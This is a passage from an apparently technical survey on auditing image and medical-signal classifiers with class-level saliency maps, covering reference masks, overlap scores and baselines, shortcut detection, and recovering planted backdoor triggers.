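| Universal perturbation, strength 32 | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Pattern, 5% of the pixels | 0.609 | 0.623 |
| Pattern with light smoothing | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Pattern with strong smoothing | 0.302 | 0.272 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The perturbation figures are plain conversion rates, but the pattern figures are predictive powers, which dividing by accuracy makes larger. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were also optimised on the entire test set, whereas the pattern search usually used a fifth of it. The two figures for unsmoothed patterns also differ from the 0.591 and 0.701 given elsewhere in the same paper, which doesn't explain the difference. Still, if a high score meant that a pattern represented the class, a strong universal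 perturbation would be the best representation available.

The smoothing results also raise doubts about the patterns. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours connected regions over scattered pixels. The main shapes changed little, but strong smoothing cut the score by half or more. They attribute this to the loss of background noise that helps the prediction. If so, about half of the effect comes from specks that a viewer would ignore, and the visible shape is only part of what the network responds to. An auditor can check this by deleting the isolated pixels and measuring the conversion rate again.

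Zhao and colleagues nevertheless see a fundamental difference. They argue that universal perturbations exploit "unlearned" regions where the network is vulnerable, while their own search has to find "well-learned" ones because it cannot alter colours. Their main evidence is an experiment in which the search could alter the canvas as well as the mask. On CIFAR-10, it then often found only part of the object, such as a deer's antlers. On ImageNet, it found nothing recognisable, and most of the selected pixels lay in the four corners of the image, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the least learned and most vulnerable regions.

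The experiment is a good reason not to optimise the canvas, but it doesn't establish that the corners are especially vulnerable. If they were, patterns there should convert more images. On the three ImageNet classes tested, they scored lower than ordinary patterns, with "tabby" falling from 0.547 to 0.164. Zhao and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that altered pixels lose much of their effect when only 5% of them are kept and moved to new images. But the experiment's only measure of how well the network has learned a region is whether the result looks like the object. An auditor using that standard would dismiss a pattern in the corner of an X-ray, even though the metal token is there.

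Both methods also follow the network's gradients towards the target class and differ only in the changes they allow. A canvas restricts the search to real colours in a real arrangement, which makes strange solutions harder to find but does not exclude them.

Other research suggests that universal perturbations reflect more than a network's weaknesses. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared a network's class scores for an image, a perturbation towards "sea lion", and the sum of the two. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image. They conclude that the perturbation contains features of the class and that the image is like noise to the network. Consistent with this, they made effective perturbations using unrelated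 images as backgrounds. However, their analysis shows only that the perturbation dominates the scores, which could also happen with a meaningless signal that the network happened to associate with sea lions.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested whether the signal is related to real images. They looked at small patches of universal perturbations and found that the most effective ones looked most like the target class, for example like a bird or a cat's head. The perturbations still partly worked after being moved sideways. Next, they added perturbations to images at random, labelled each image with the class its perturbation aimed at, and trained new networks on these images, in which only the perturbation predicted the label. The best network correctly classified 23.2% of unaltered photographs from ten classes, compared with 10%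 for guessing.

Universal perturbations therefore contain some evidence that real images share, contrary to the idea that they exploit only what the network has not learned. The amount is small compared with that in perturbations made separately for each image, which gave 74.5% under the same procedure even though they look like noise to people. A recognisable shape is evidently a poor guide to how much class evidence a pattern contains.

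Learned evidence and weakness thus seem to differ only in degree, and an auditor has to test each pattern for the difference. The retraining experiment of Park and colleagues would work for patterns found on a canvas. The auditor would paste the patterns onto random images, train a new network to tell the patterns apart, and test that network on real images. Accuracy near chance would mean that the patterns have little in common with their classes. Testing whether a pattern also works on other networks is less informative, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer very well.

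Neither test shows that the original network uses the feature in real images. To check this, the auditor has to remove the feature from images of the class and see whether the prediction changes. As the class masks for network traffic showed, part of an input may be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it.

### A checklist

The checks below start with the quickest. The comparison with random networks takes longest for patterns found by optimisation. Akhtar and Jalwana report 14 to 19 minutes per map, so 20 random networks would take about five to six hours per class.

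| Check | Good result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shift all inputs and adjust the biases | Same pattern | The method responds to the encoding of the data |
| Split the examples in half | Similar patterns | Too few examples, or several forms of the class |
| Try at least five canvases | Similar patterns and scores | Several kinds of evidence, or a pattern that copies its canvas |
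| Delete isolated pixels | Similar conversion rate | The visible shape is not what works |
| Remove the feature from real images of the class | Predictions change | The network can do without the feature |
| Randomise all weights, 20 times | Different pattern, weaker effect | The pattern comes from the inputs, the architecture or the optimiser |
| Train a new network on the patterns alone | Well above chance on real images | The pattern exploits a weakness |

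## Comparing the pattern with the evidence experts expect

Once a pattern has passed these checks, the auditor can compare it with the expected evidence, most quickly by eye. Liu, Yadav and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the design of convolutional neural networks for automatic detection* for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They combined the gradient maps of all their validation scans and reported that the network focused on grey matter around the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and around the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Both fit known signs of the disease. The network also focused on other regions, which they left for later research. Comparing by eye doesn't show how much of the pattern fits medical knowledge. To measure that, the auditor has to mark where the expected evidence lies and calculate how much the pattern overlaps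 with it.

### Making a reference mask

A reference mask marks the input regions where the expected evidence lies, usually with 1s inside them and 0s elsewhere. It must use the same coordinate frame as the pattern, so most of the work with such masks involves brain scans and heart recordings.

If many studies have already examined a disease, the auditor can combine their findings. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) combined 77 published comparisons of local brain tissue, covering 1,699 people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment and 2,118 healthy controls. The comparisons reported 773 affected locations. Software blurred each location and kept only the clusters where the reports coincided more often than chance would explain. The comparisons were independent of the scans that Wang and colleagues used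 for their network.

Such a mask shows where a disease changes the brain on average, which can differ from the regions a classifier needs. If two regions shrink together, a network can classify well using only one of them. Its pattern will then miss half of the mask, although nothing is wrong with the network or the pattern.

The expected evidence can also come from medical guidelines. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, study heart recordings, for which guidelines specify the part of the heartbeat a doctor should examine for each condition. Two cardiologists translated the guidelines into masks, each with a start and end point on a standardised heartbeat of 500 time steps. When Gumpfer and colleagues moved these boundaries by 10 steps, their main conclusions held. When they widened the masks by 20 steps, several explanation methods looked much better, because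 the masks now included part of the tallest wave in the heartbeat. Any comparison is therefore worth repeating with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger mask.

### Scores and baselines

The Dice overlap compares the mask $B$ with the set $A$ of positions where the pattern exceeds some threshold:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice overlap is 0 if the pattern and the mask have no position in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose an X-ray has 1,000 cells, the mask covers 100 of them, and the pattern covers 50, of which 30 lie in the mask. The Dice overlap is then $2 \times 30 / (50 + 100) = 0.40$.

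Many studies instead report the share of relevance inside the mask:

$$\frac{\sum_i B_i R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the size of the pattern's value at position $i$. This score needs no threshold. If all 50 cells in the example have the same value, it is $30/50$, or 60%. Now suppose a lower threshold lets the pattern grow to 120 cells, with 55 in the mask. The Dice overlap rises to 0.50 but the share inside falls to 46%. Dice penalises a pattern for missing parts of the mask, whereas a pattern with all its relevance on a single cell in the mask would have a perfect share. The auditor should report both.

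Neither number means much without a baseline. If the mask covers a fraction $p$ of the image and the pattern consists of a fraction $q$ chosen at random, the expected Dice overlap is

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

In the example, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, which gives an expected overlap of 0.07. The expected overlap rises with $q$, so a meaningless pattern scores highest, at $2p/(1+p)$, when it covers the whole image. That score is 0.18 if the mask covers 10% of the image and 0.75 if it covers 60%. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) includes this whole-image baseline and notes that it scores well for scenes because their masks cover most of the picture.

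The whole-image baseline is particularly important if someone has tuned the threshold, because tuning could lift even a meaningless map to about the baseline's score, $2p/(1+p)$. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, compares saliency maps with experts' markings on heart recordings using whichever threshold, in steps of 0.01, gives the highest Dice overlap.

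The obvious baseline for the share of relevance is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, recommend instead measuring the baseline by scoring random maps with the same procedure as the real ones. For heart ultrasound videos, this gave baselines of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose hearts take up less of the picture. Other useful baselines are the raw input treated as a saliency map, the pattern from an untrained network, and the weights of a simple linear model.

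### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Wang and colleagues trained five networks on scans of 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy controls. They split the scans into five parts and left a different part out of each network's training, so that each scan had a network that had not trained on it. The networks classified 87.2% of the scans correctly. The researchers computed three saliency maps for each scan, using integrated gradients, LRP and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation. They averaged the 502 maps from each method. Each average combines patients and controls, so it is not strictly a pattern for either class.

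A linear support vector machine, trained as a baseline, classified 81.2% of the scans correctly. A linear model's score has the same gradient for every input, so the model's weights are already its average gradient map.

The maps were much more scattered than the mask, which the meta-analysis software had blurred. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed each map at 16 different widths, kept an unsmoothed version, and applied 50 thresholds to each version, producing 850 candidates per method. The table gives the best Dice overlap for each method.

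| Map | Best Dice overlap | Smoothing width |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Weights of the linear model | 0.479 | 12 mm |

The best maps all highlighted the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, as one would hope. Their scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of 850, chosen using the mask. Every method had the same number of attempts, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, although the gap of 0.01 between the top two is too small to interpret. An auditor could avoid this inflation by fixing the smoothing width in advance, for example at the width the meta-analysis used.

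Smoothing raised the score of the linear weights by more than 0.3, so they must have scored below 0.18 without it. The network maps gained at most 0.16 to 0.19. Before smoothing, the linear weights covered most of the grey matter and were only slightly larger in the relevant regions. A wide blur averages out the scatter and leaves this slight difference. The smoothed score is therefore evidence about broad regions of the brain, and gives little indication of whether any particular spot in the original map was meaningful.

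The linear baseline, a model without hidden layers, scored within 0.071 of the best network map, so most of the overlap doesn't depend on anything that only a deep network could learn. The scores for LRP and integrated gradients differ by 0.048, although both methods explained the same five networks. That difference is larger than the 0.023 gap between LRP and the linear model, so for someone using LRP, switching to integrated gradients would change the score more than replacing the network with a linear model.

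Wang and colleagues also tried the area under the ROC curve. Because the mask is so small, this measure kept rising with more smoothing and favoured maps that selected no part of the brain. Precision-recall curves did not have this problem and led to smoothing widths similar to those from the Dice overlap.

One test of how high a good map can score used artificial scans in which only the hippocampus differed between the classes. With scans from 250 people, the best Dice overlaps were 0.804 for integrated gradients, 0.766 for LRP, 0.763 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.744 for the linear weights. Even though the correct region was known, the best map scored well below 1, which would be a perfect overlap. When all the artificial scans came from one person, the linear weights scored 0.694, far above LRP (0.581) and guided Grad-CAM (0.593), although the network classified the scans more accurately than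 the linear model. A low overlap can evidently result from the explanation method.

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study that shares two researchers with this one, casts further doubt on some of the methods. It used about 45,000 brain scans and tasks designed so that the relevant region was known in advance. Ordinarily, a network trained to estimate the volume of the hippocampus could rely on the size of the ventricles, because the two are correlated. If the map then highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network was using a proxy. To prevent this, the researchers removed from each measurement whatever other brain measurements could predict, so that the networks could get the answer only from the target region. Erasing that region from the scans made the networks' predictions nearly worthless,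 as intended.

Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region in these tasks, and the standard variants of LRP highlighted regions irrelevant to the answer. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. The ranking was roughly reversed on ordinary photographs. Integrated gradients was not among the listed methods, so its lead in the Alzheimer's study has not been tested this way. The overlap in that study is now harder to trust for LRP and guided Grad-CAM.

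### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads, each measuring it from a different direction. Each beat appears as a small P wave, then a tall, narrow QRS complex, whose highest point is the R-peak, and then a T wave. Two studies combined saliency maps over many beats from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings, and reached different conclusions about which maps to trust.

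Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, began by choosing a method. They trained two kinds of convolutional network to predict the height of the P wave, the R-peak or the T wave, and checked whether each method highlighted the wave in question. According to their text, only plain gradient maps did so in all six experiments. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the QRS complex, whichever wave the network had to measure. (A figure caption in the same paper attributes this fault to all four methods, so the gradient maps may have passed less clearly than the text suggests.)

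Next, they trained networks to diagnose heart conditions. For each condition, they took the 100 recordings with the highest predicted probability, extracted the beats from 300 milliseconds before the R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it, and combined the aligned gradient maps. They also added up the relevance for each lead and each segment of the beat, then compared the highest-ranking segments with the rules cardiologists use.

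For an enlarged left ventricle, both networks relied most on the R-peaks in leads V5, V1 and V6. A common rule adds the height of the R-peak in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1. The pattern fits the first half of this rule well but shows little sign of the S wave. For an old infarction in the lower wall of the heart, the rules use leads II, III and aVF. The networks used the expected part of the beat in all three, and also in aVL. Wagner and colleagues consider this very good agreement. Under a strict mask, aVL would count as an error, though probably wrongly, because only two of the six limb leads are independent and a network can get much of the same information from any of them.

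They describe these results as quantitative evidence that the networks follow cardiologists' rules. The relevance of each segment is a number, but they judged the agreement with the rules by reading the rankings, without an overlap score or a chance level. The 100 most confident predictions are also likely to be textbook cases. A map of positions can't show whether a network uses the width of the QRS complex or its height. To test for width, they had to look for a direction in the network's hidden layers that represented wide complexes, and they found that it raised the score for the condition that wide complexes define.

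Gumpfer and colleagues supplied the missing score. They trained four networks, one for each of four conditions, and applied 13 gradient-based methods to every recording that a network had correctly identified as showing its condition. They kept only positive relevance, scaled each map to a maximum of 1 and added everything up over all beats and leads. The score is the share of this relevance that falls inside the guideline mask. Because the masks differ in size, they also calculated a normalised score:

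$$\frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{100 - C_{\text{random}}} \times 100$$

Here $C$ is the share in percent and $C_{\text{random}}$ is the share for a map of random numbers. Chance is 0 and a perfect result is 100. The table shows five of the 13 methods and the two baselines.

| Map | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Worst normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
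| LRP with the sign of the input | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% | 41.5 |
| Gradient times input | 56.9% | 47.7% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 15.5 |
| Plain gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% | −8.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% | −14.6 |
| LRP | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% | −54.0 |
| Random numbers | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0 |
| The recording itself | 12.2% | 35.1% | 60.7% | 46.5% | −33.1 |

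In both bundle branch blocks, which delay the electrical signal on one side of the heart, the mask covers the tall QRS complex. In AV block and ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), it covers a stretch where the signal is nearly flat. Methods that multiply by the input, or compare it with a baseline, tend to put relevance wherever the signal is large, so they did very well on the bundle branch blocks, but several did worse than random numbers on ischaemia. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition. Keeping only the sign of the input largely solved the problem.

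An auditor who tested LRP only on bundle branch blocks would have found 97.0% and 93.9% of the relevance where experts expect it, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Averaging over the conditions would also have hidden the failure, so Gumpfer and colleagues rank the methods by their worst result.

For ischaemia, ordinary LRP put 4.6% of its relevance in the expected segment and the other version of LRP put 63.8% there, for the same network and recordings. At least one of them must misrepresent the network. Gumpfer and colleagues argue that this makes the ranking of the methods informative, even though they measured only agreement with the guidelines and not faithfulness. But their argument works only if the network uses the expected segment. If it relied on the R-peak instead, ordinary LRP would be the more faithful method, and the network's high accuracy doesn't rule this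 out. The better evidence against ordinary LRP is that its maps follow the height of the signal in much the same way for all four networks, although the conditions are very different. Erasing the segment from the recordings and checking whether the predictions changed would have tested directly whether the network uses it. Gumpfer and colleagues decided against such tests because an altered heartbeat may no longer look like a real one.

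The studies also reached different results on plain gradients. Wagner and colleagues chose them as the most reliable of four methods, while Gumpfer and colleagues found that they performed below chance for ischaemia. Both results can be true, since Wagner and colleagues did not test ischaemia in their main comparison and plain gradients did well on the other three conditions.

The disagreement over Grad-CAM has more to do with scale. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared 11 methods on recordings of about eight seconds in which some beats were abnormal. For each method, they took the highest-scoring points, matching the number of points in the abnormal beats, and divided the number of points common to both sets by the number in at least one. Grad-CAM scored 0.485, integrated gradients 0.224, plain gradients 0.190 and random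 values 0.109. Wagner and colleagues had rejected Grad-CAM because it could not pick out the right wave within a beat. A coarse map may well locate an abnormal beat but not a wave within it, so the auditor should test a method at the same scale as the expected evidence.

### Subtracting one class from another

Average maps of two classes often look alike, because the network examines the same regions whichever class it ends up predicting. Subtracting one average from the other removes what they share. Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, did this with a network that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls:

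$$R_{\text{diff}} = \bar{R}_{\text{controls}} - \bar{R}_{\text{patients}}$$

Values are positive where relevance was higher in controls and negative where it was higher in patients. The scans measured a magnetic property that increases with the amount of iron in grey matter. In people with the disease, iron builds up in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, so the researchers expected to find differences there.

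Like Kondapaneni and colleagues with their bird network, they used a form of LRP that gives a separate map for each learned feature, here each channel of a hidden layer. For the most important channel, the right basal ganglia received about twice as much relevance as the left in controls (0.0258 against 0.0129). An average map would therefore draw attention to the right side. In patients, the right side received almost the same amount (0.0271), but the left side's relevance fell to 0.0077. The subtraction shows that only the left side distinguished the groups.

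The next most important channel had the opposite pattern on the left, with 0.0025 in controls and 0.0072 in patients. Simply adding the two channels would nearly cancel their differences of +0.0052 and −0.0047. A difference map for the whole network can therefore be blank in a region where two channels have opposite differences between the groups.

A difference map may also reflect the scans more than the network. Take a linear model with weights $w$ and maps made by multiplying the weights by the input. The difference map is then

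$$w \odot (\bar{x}_{\text{controls}} - \bar{x}_{\text{patients}})$$

which is the difference between the average scans, weighted by the model. To judge how much the model adds, the auditor should look at the difference between the average scans as well. In this case the model evidently added something. The magnetic measurement was higher in patients on both sides of the basal ganglia, but the most important channel responded differently only on the left.

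Tinauer and colleagues had also trained the network to keep its relevance inside the brain, and used only networks with at least 95% of it there, so the maps were bound to highlight brain tissue. The finding about the basal ganglia is more meaningful because the training did not favour them over other parts of the brain. However, it comes from the best of 30 training runs, which had an average balanced accuracy of 75.6%.

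The choice of saliency method matters just as much when one group's maps are subtracted from another's. Siegel and colleagues took a network that estimates age from brain scans and compared its maps for people with multiple sclerosis with those for healthy controls. The ventricles mattered more in the patients according to LRP, but less according to SmoothGrad.

### What agreement and disagreement mean

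A pattern may agree or disagree with the reference mask, and it may or may not reflect the network. The conclusion depends on both.

| | The pattern reflects the network | The pattern does not reflect the network |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the mask | The network probably uses the expected evidence | The agreement comes from the method or the data, and the network may use something else |
| It disagrees with the mask | The network uses a shortcut, a harmless aid or a real sign that the mask omits | The explanation is wrong, and the network may be fine |

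The upper right-hand case is the most dangerous for an auditor because nothing about it looks wrong. Han and Kim show how common it can be in a study of two networks, a transformer and a convolutional network, that estimate from ultrasound videos what fraction of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The saliency maps overlapped with the ventricle 3.55 times as much as expected by chance for the transformer and 4.20 times as much for the convolutional network.

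They then replaced the ventricle in the videos with pixels drawn from the surrounding tissue, and compared the effect with replacing an equally large area elsewhere. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's prediction six times as much as replacing the other area, but the transformer's only twice as much. In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the other regions that the map highlighted made a noticeable difference. Yet in those cases the maps still overlapped with the ventricle 3.39 times as much as expected by chance, almost the same as when the prediction did depend on the ventricle.

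The maps may point there because the ventricle is so prominent in the image. If so, averaging them would not remove the error. The two networks also needed different saliency methods, so even the modest gap between 3.55 and 4.20 may come from the methods rather than the networks.

The replacement test removes the structure of the ventricle but leaves a patch of similar brightness in the same place, so it would miss a network that used only the ventricle's position. The test can also mislead if it leaves the ventricle in some frames. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two frames that experts had marked, out of 32, the transformer seemed not to use it at all, because the other 30 frames still showed it.

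When a pattern differs from the mask but tests of faithfulness support the pattern, the mask may be incomplete. Han and Kim looked for cases in which the prediction depended on a highlighted region outside the ventricle but not on the ventricle itself. The rate was 3.3% for the transformer and 4.8% for the convolutional network, so an incomplete mask explained only a small part of their results. Siegel and colleagues point out that a region can also help a network without containing any sign of the disease. For example, a network might use head size to judge whether a hippocampus is unusually small. The head would then appear in the pattern, and a doctor might mistake it for a symptom.

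A saliency pattern that differs from the evidence experts expect can also reveal something new, as a further experiment by Wagner and colleagues suggests. They clustered the saliency maps of all recordings diagnosed with an infarction in the front wall of the heart near the septum. In one group, the R-peak was missing from leads V1 to V3, a sign of severe damage. In the other, a small R-peak remained in at least some of these leads. For the simpler of their two networks, 69% of the recordings in this milder group came from women, compared with 53% of all recordings with the diagnosis. Despite their label, the network on average gave the recordings in this group a lower probability of an infarction of the front wall (0.27) than of a normal heart (0.41).

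They examined ten of the women's recordings in detail and concluded that a cardiologist today would consider them normal variants. The labels followed an older diagnostic standard. In this case, the network's disagreement with the labels revealed a problem with the labels themselves. An auditor who trusted them would have recorded the disagreements as missed infarctions.

Ten recordings from a single group are not much evidence. The evidence would be stronger if cardiologists reviewed recordings from both groups without knowing which was which, and if the same two groups appeared in data from another hospital. The second test would also help distinguish a new sign of disease from a shortcut, since a real sign should still predict the diagnosis at a hospital with different equipment, staff and labelling habits.

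## Finding shortcuts and planted triggers

A reference mask covers the regions where the evidence for a class should be. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can draw the mask over that shortcut instead and measure how much saliency falls on it. This is harder if the auditor suspects that the network relies on something, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, but doesn't know which part of the image reveals it, and hardest if the auditor has no particular shortcut in mind.

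### Saliency on a known artefact

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, worked with 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. Doctors mark biopsy sites with ink, and about two thirds of the photographs show such marks, which are not expected evidence for any diagnosis. A separate network marked the inked pixels in each image $X$, giving a mask $A(X)$. The first score is the mean saliency inside this mask:

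$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A(X)} g(X)_{ij}$$

where $g(X)$ is the saliency map. The second score is the share of the top-ranked pixels, $P_n(X)$, that are inked:

$$\frac{|P_n(X)\cap A(X)|}{|P_n(X)|}$$

Averaging either score over the images of a class gives one number per class. The mask follows the ink in each image, so the images don't need to be aligned.

Suppose an image has 1,000 cells, ink covers 50 of them, and the saliency values add up to the network's confidence of 0.8. If the values on the inked cells add up to 0.2, the mean saliency is 0.004 on the ink and about 0.0006 elsewhere. If 30 of the 100 highest-ranked cells are inked, the second score, which is the inked share of those cells, is 30%, compared with 5% for a random ranking. The mean doesn't reflect the size of the artefact. Ink on 200 cells with the same mean of 0.004 would account for the entire 0.8. The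 mean also requires saliency values on the same scale in every image, whereas the second score uses only ranks.

Pfau and colleagues trained the same kind of network on several versions of the data. In the original version, the share of inked images ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. In a balanced version, it was 66% for every class. Saliency on ink varied more between classes for the network trained on the original data (a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.003), as expected if it used ink as a shortcut, but the difference was not statistically significant.

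Saliency for melanoma was consistently high on ink. Pfau and colleagues conclude that the original network used ink as evidence for melanoma and for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Only 58% of the images in each of these classes were inked, which is below the overall rate, so judging by label frequencies alone, ink would be weak evidence against both. An auditor who checked only those frequencies would therefore have suspected the wrong classes. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink resembles dark skin pigment, which is plausible but untested.

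The errors support their reading. When they added validation images in order of increasing saliency on ink, accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis and fell for the other classes, as it would if ink pushed predictions towards those two. In another test, they replaced everything except the ink with the image's average colour. The original network's prediction stayed the same for 52% of the images, while the balanced network's prediction changed to "other" for 79%. Accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem, since the two networks had almost the same AUC on inked images (0.744 and 0.746).

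The choice of score and saliency method mattered here too. Pfau and colleagues tried four combinations, and two did not predict the original network's errors.

### Clustering when there is no suspect

Clustering saliency maps can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

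Researchers compared a neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they mostly highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision and hardly affected the neural network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its classification from "car" to "horse".

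A person had to notice the tag in individual maps. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, automates most of this work. It computes an LRP map for every image of interest and groups the maps by spectral clustering. In its basic form, spectral clustering measures the similarity $W_{kl}$ of every pair of maps and computes the eigenvalues of the matrix $D - W$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each map's total similarity. If the maps formed three completely separate groups, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. With real maps, the number of small eigenvalues before a large jump suggests the number of groups.

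For the older classifier's horse images, SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse and rider
- the source tag in portrait-format photographs
- the source tag in landscape-format photographs
- wooden hurdles and other things associated with riding

The tag probably forms two groups because it appears in a different place in each format. The number of groups can therefore differ from the number of kinds of evidence.

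SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

A shortcut forms its own group only if the network relies on it in some images and not in others. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same corner, the maps might form a single group. A simple average of the maps would then show the tag clearly, so it makes sense to look at both the groups and the average.

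### Finding where a suspected attribute shows

Neither of these methods helps much if people cannot see the shortcut. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this situation, called OSCAR. The auditor has to name the suspected attribute but doesn't need to know where it appears.

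OSCAR compares the network under audit ($T$) with two others. One ($B$) performs the same task but was trained on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly balanced. The other ($A$) predicts the attribute. For each network, OSCAR computes saliency maps of the test images, divides them into regions and ranks the regions within each image. It then takes each region's median rank across images, which gives one ranking of regions per network.

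If $T$ and $A$ rank the regions similarly, the audited network may be using the attribute. But they may also agree because both tasks depend on the same part of the image. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain and correlates the rest. In terms of the ordinary correlations $\rho$ between the three rankings, this partial correlation is

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

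Suppose $\rho_{TA}$ is 0.56 and $\rho_{AB}$ is 0.7. If $\rho_{TB}$ is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0, because the balanced network fully explains the similarity. If $\rho_{TB}$ is only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.51, and the similarity needs another explanation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of faces (the CelebA dataset), fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (CheXpert), and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (ADNI). The attribute was always sex, and they made it a strong shortcut. Only 25 of the 10,000 training photographs of faces showed blond men, and only 25 showed women who were not blond. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

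Such high values are not surprising, because hair colour matched sex in 99.5% of the training photographs, which made the audited network nearly a sex classifier. More informatively, the partial correlation fell as Achara and colleagues added examples that contradicted the shortcut. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict sex from a ResNet-50's internal features almost equally well whether the network had learned from the skewed photographs (an AUC of 0.982) or the balanced ones (0.972). A network can evidently contain information about an attribute without relying on it for the task.

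To locate the shortcut, OSCAR scores each region by its contribution to the partial correlation. High scores were mainly on the lower face for face images and were widely spread for X-rays. The score multiplies two deviations, one from each network's ranking, so it is also positive when both networks rank a region unexpectedly low. An auditor should check the rankings before calling a high-scoring region a shortcut.

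Achara and colleagues also tested whether the regions matter by reducing the influence of regions associated with the shortcut, and increasing that of regions associated with the task, in the network's last layers. The table gives the accuracy for whichever combination of label and sex the network performed worst on.

| Network and images | Unchanged | With OSCAR's regions | With shuffled regions |
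|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Inception-v3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Inception-v3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

This is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that affect the predictions for faces, but the benefit for X-rays was small or absent. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because fluid around the lungs has no fixed location, so there was no consistent region to strengthen.

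For the pneumonia network, the suspected attribute would be the hospital, and the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals could serve as $A$. The auditor would also need enough balanced data to train $B$ and images that are at least roughly aligned. As tested, OSCAR pools all classes, so it doesn't show which class a shortcut supports.

### Planted triggers as a test

Planted triggers offer a test with a known answer, whereas nobody knows for certain what a network has learned from a natural shortcut. In the simplest attack, BadNets, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but predicts the target class whenever the pattern appears. The auditor has no image that contains the trigger, so an ordinary saliency map is of little use for finding it,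 but a class-level pattern doesn't require such an image.

Zhao and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-50 in this way on CIFAR-10, then ran their search on it with patterns limited to 1% of the image, or about ten pixels. The search recovered patterns that closely resembled the trigger. When training included randomly shifted, cropped and flipped images, the recovered patterns were somewhat displaced and altered. They then poisoned each of the ten classes in turn. On average, the 1% patterns were highly predictive on the poisoned networks but had almost no predictive power on a clean one.

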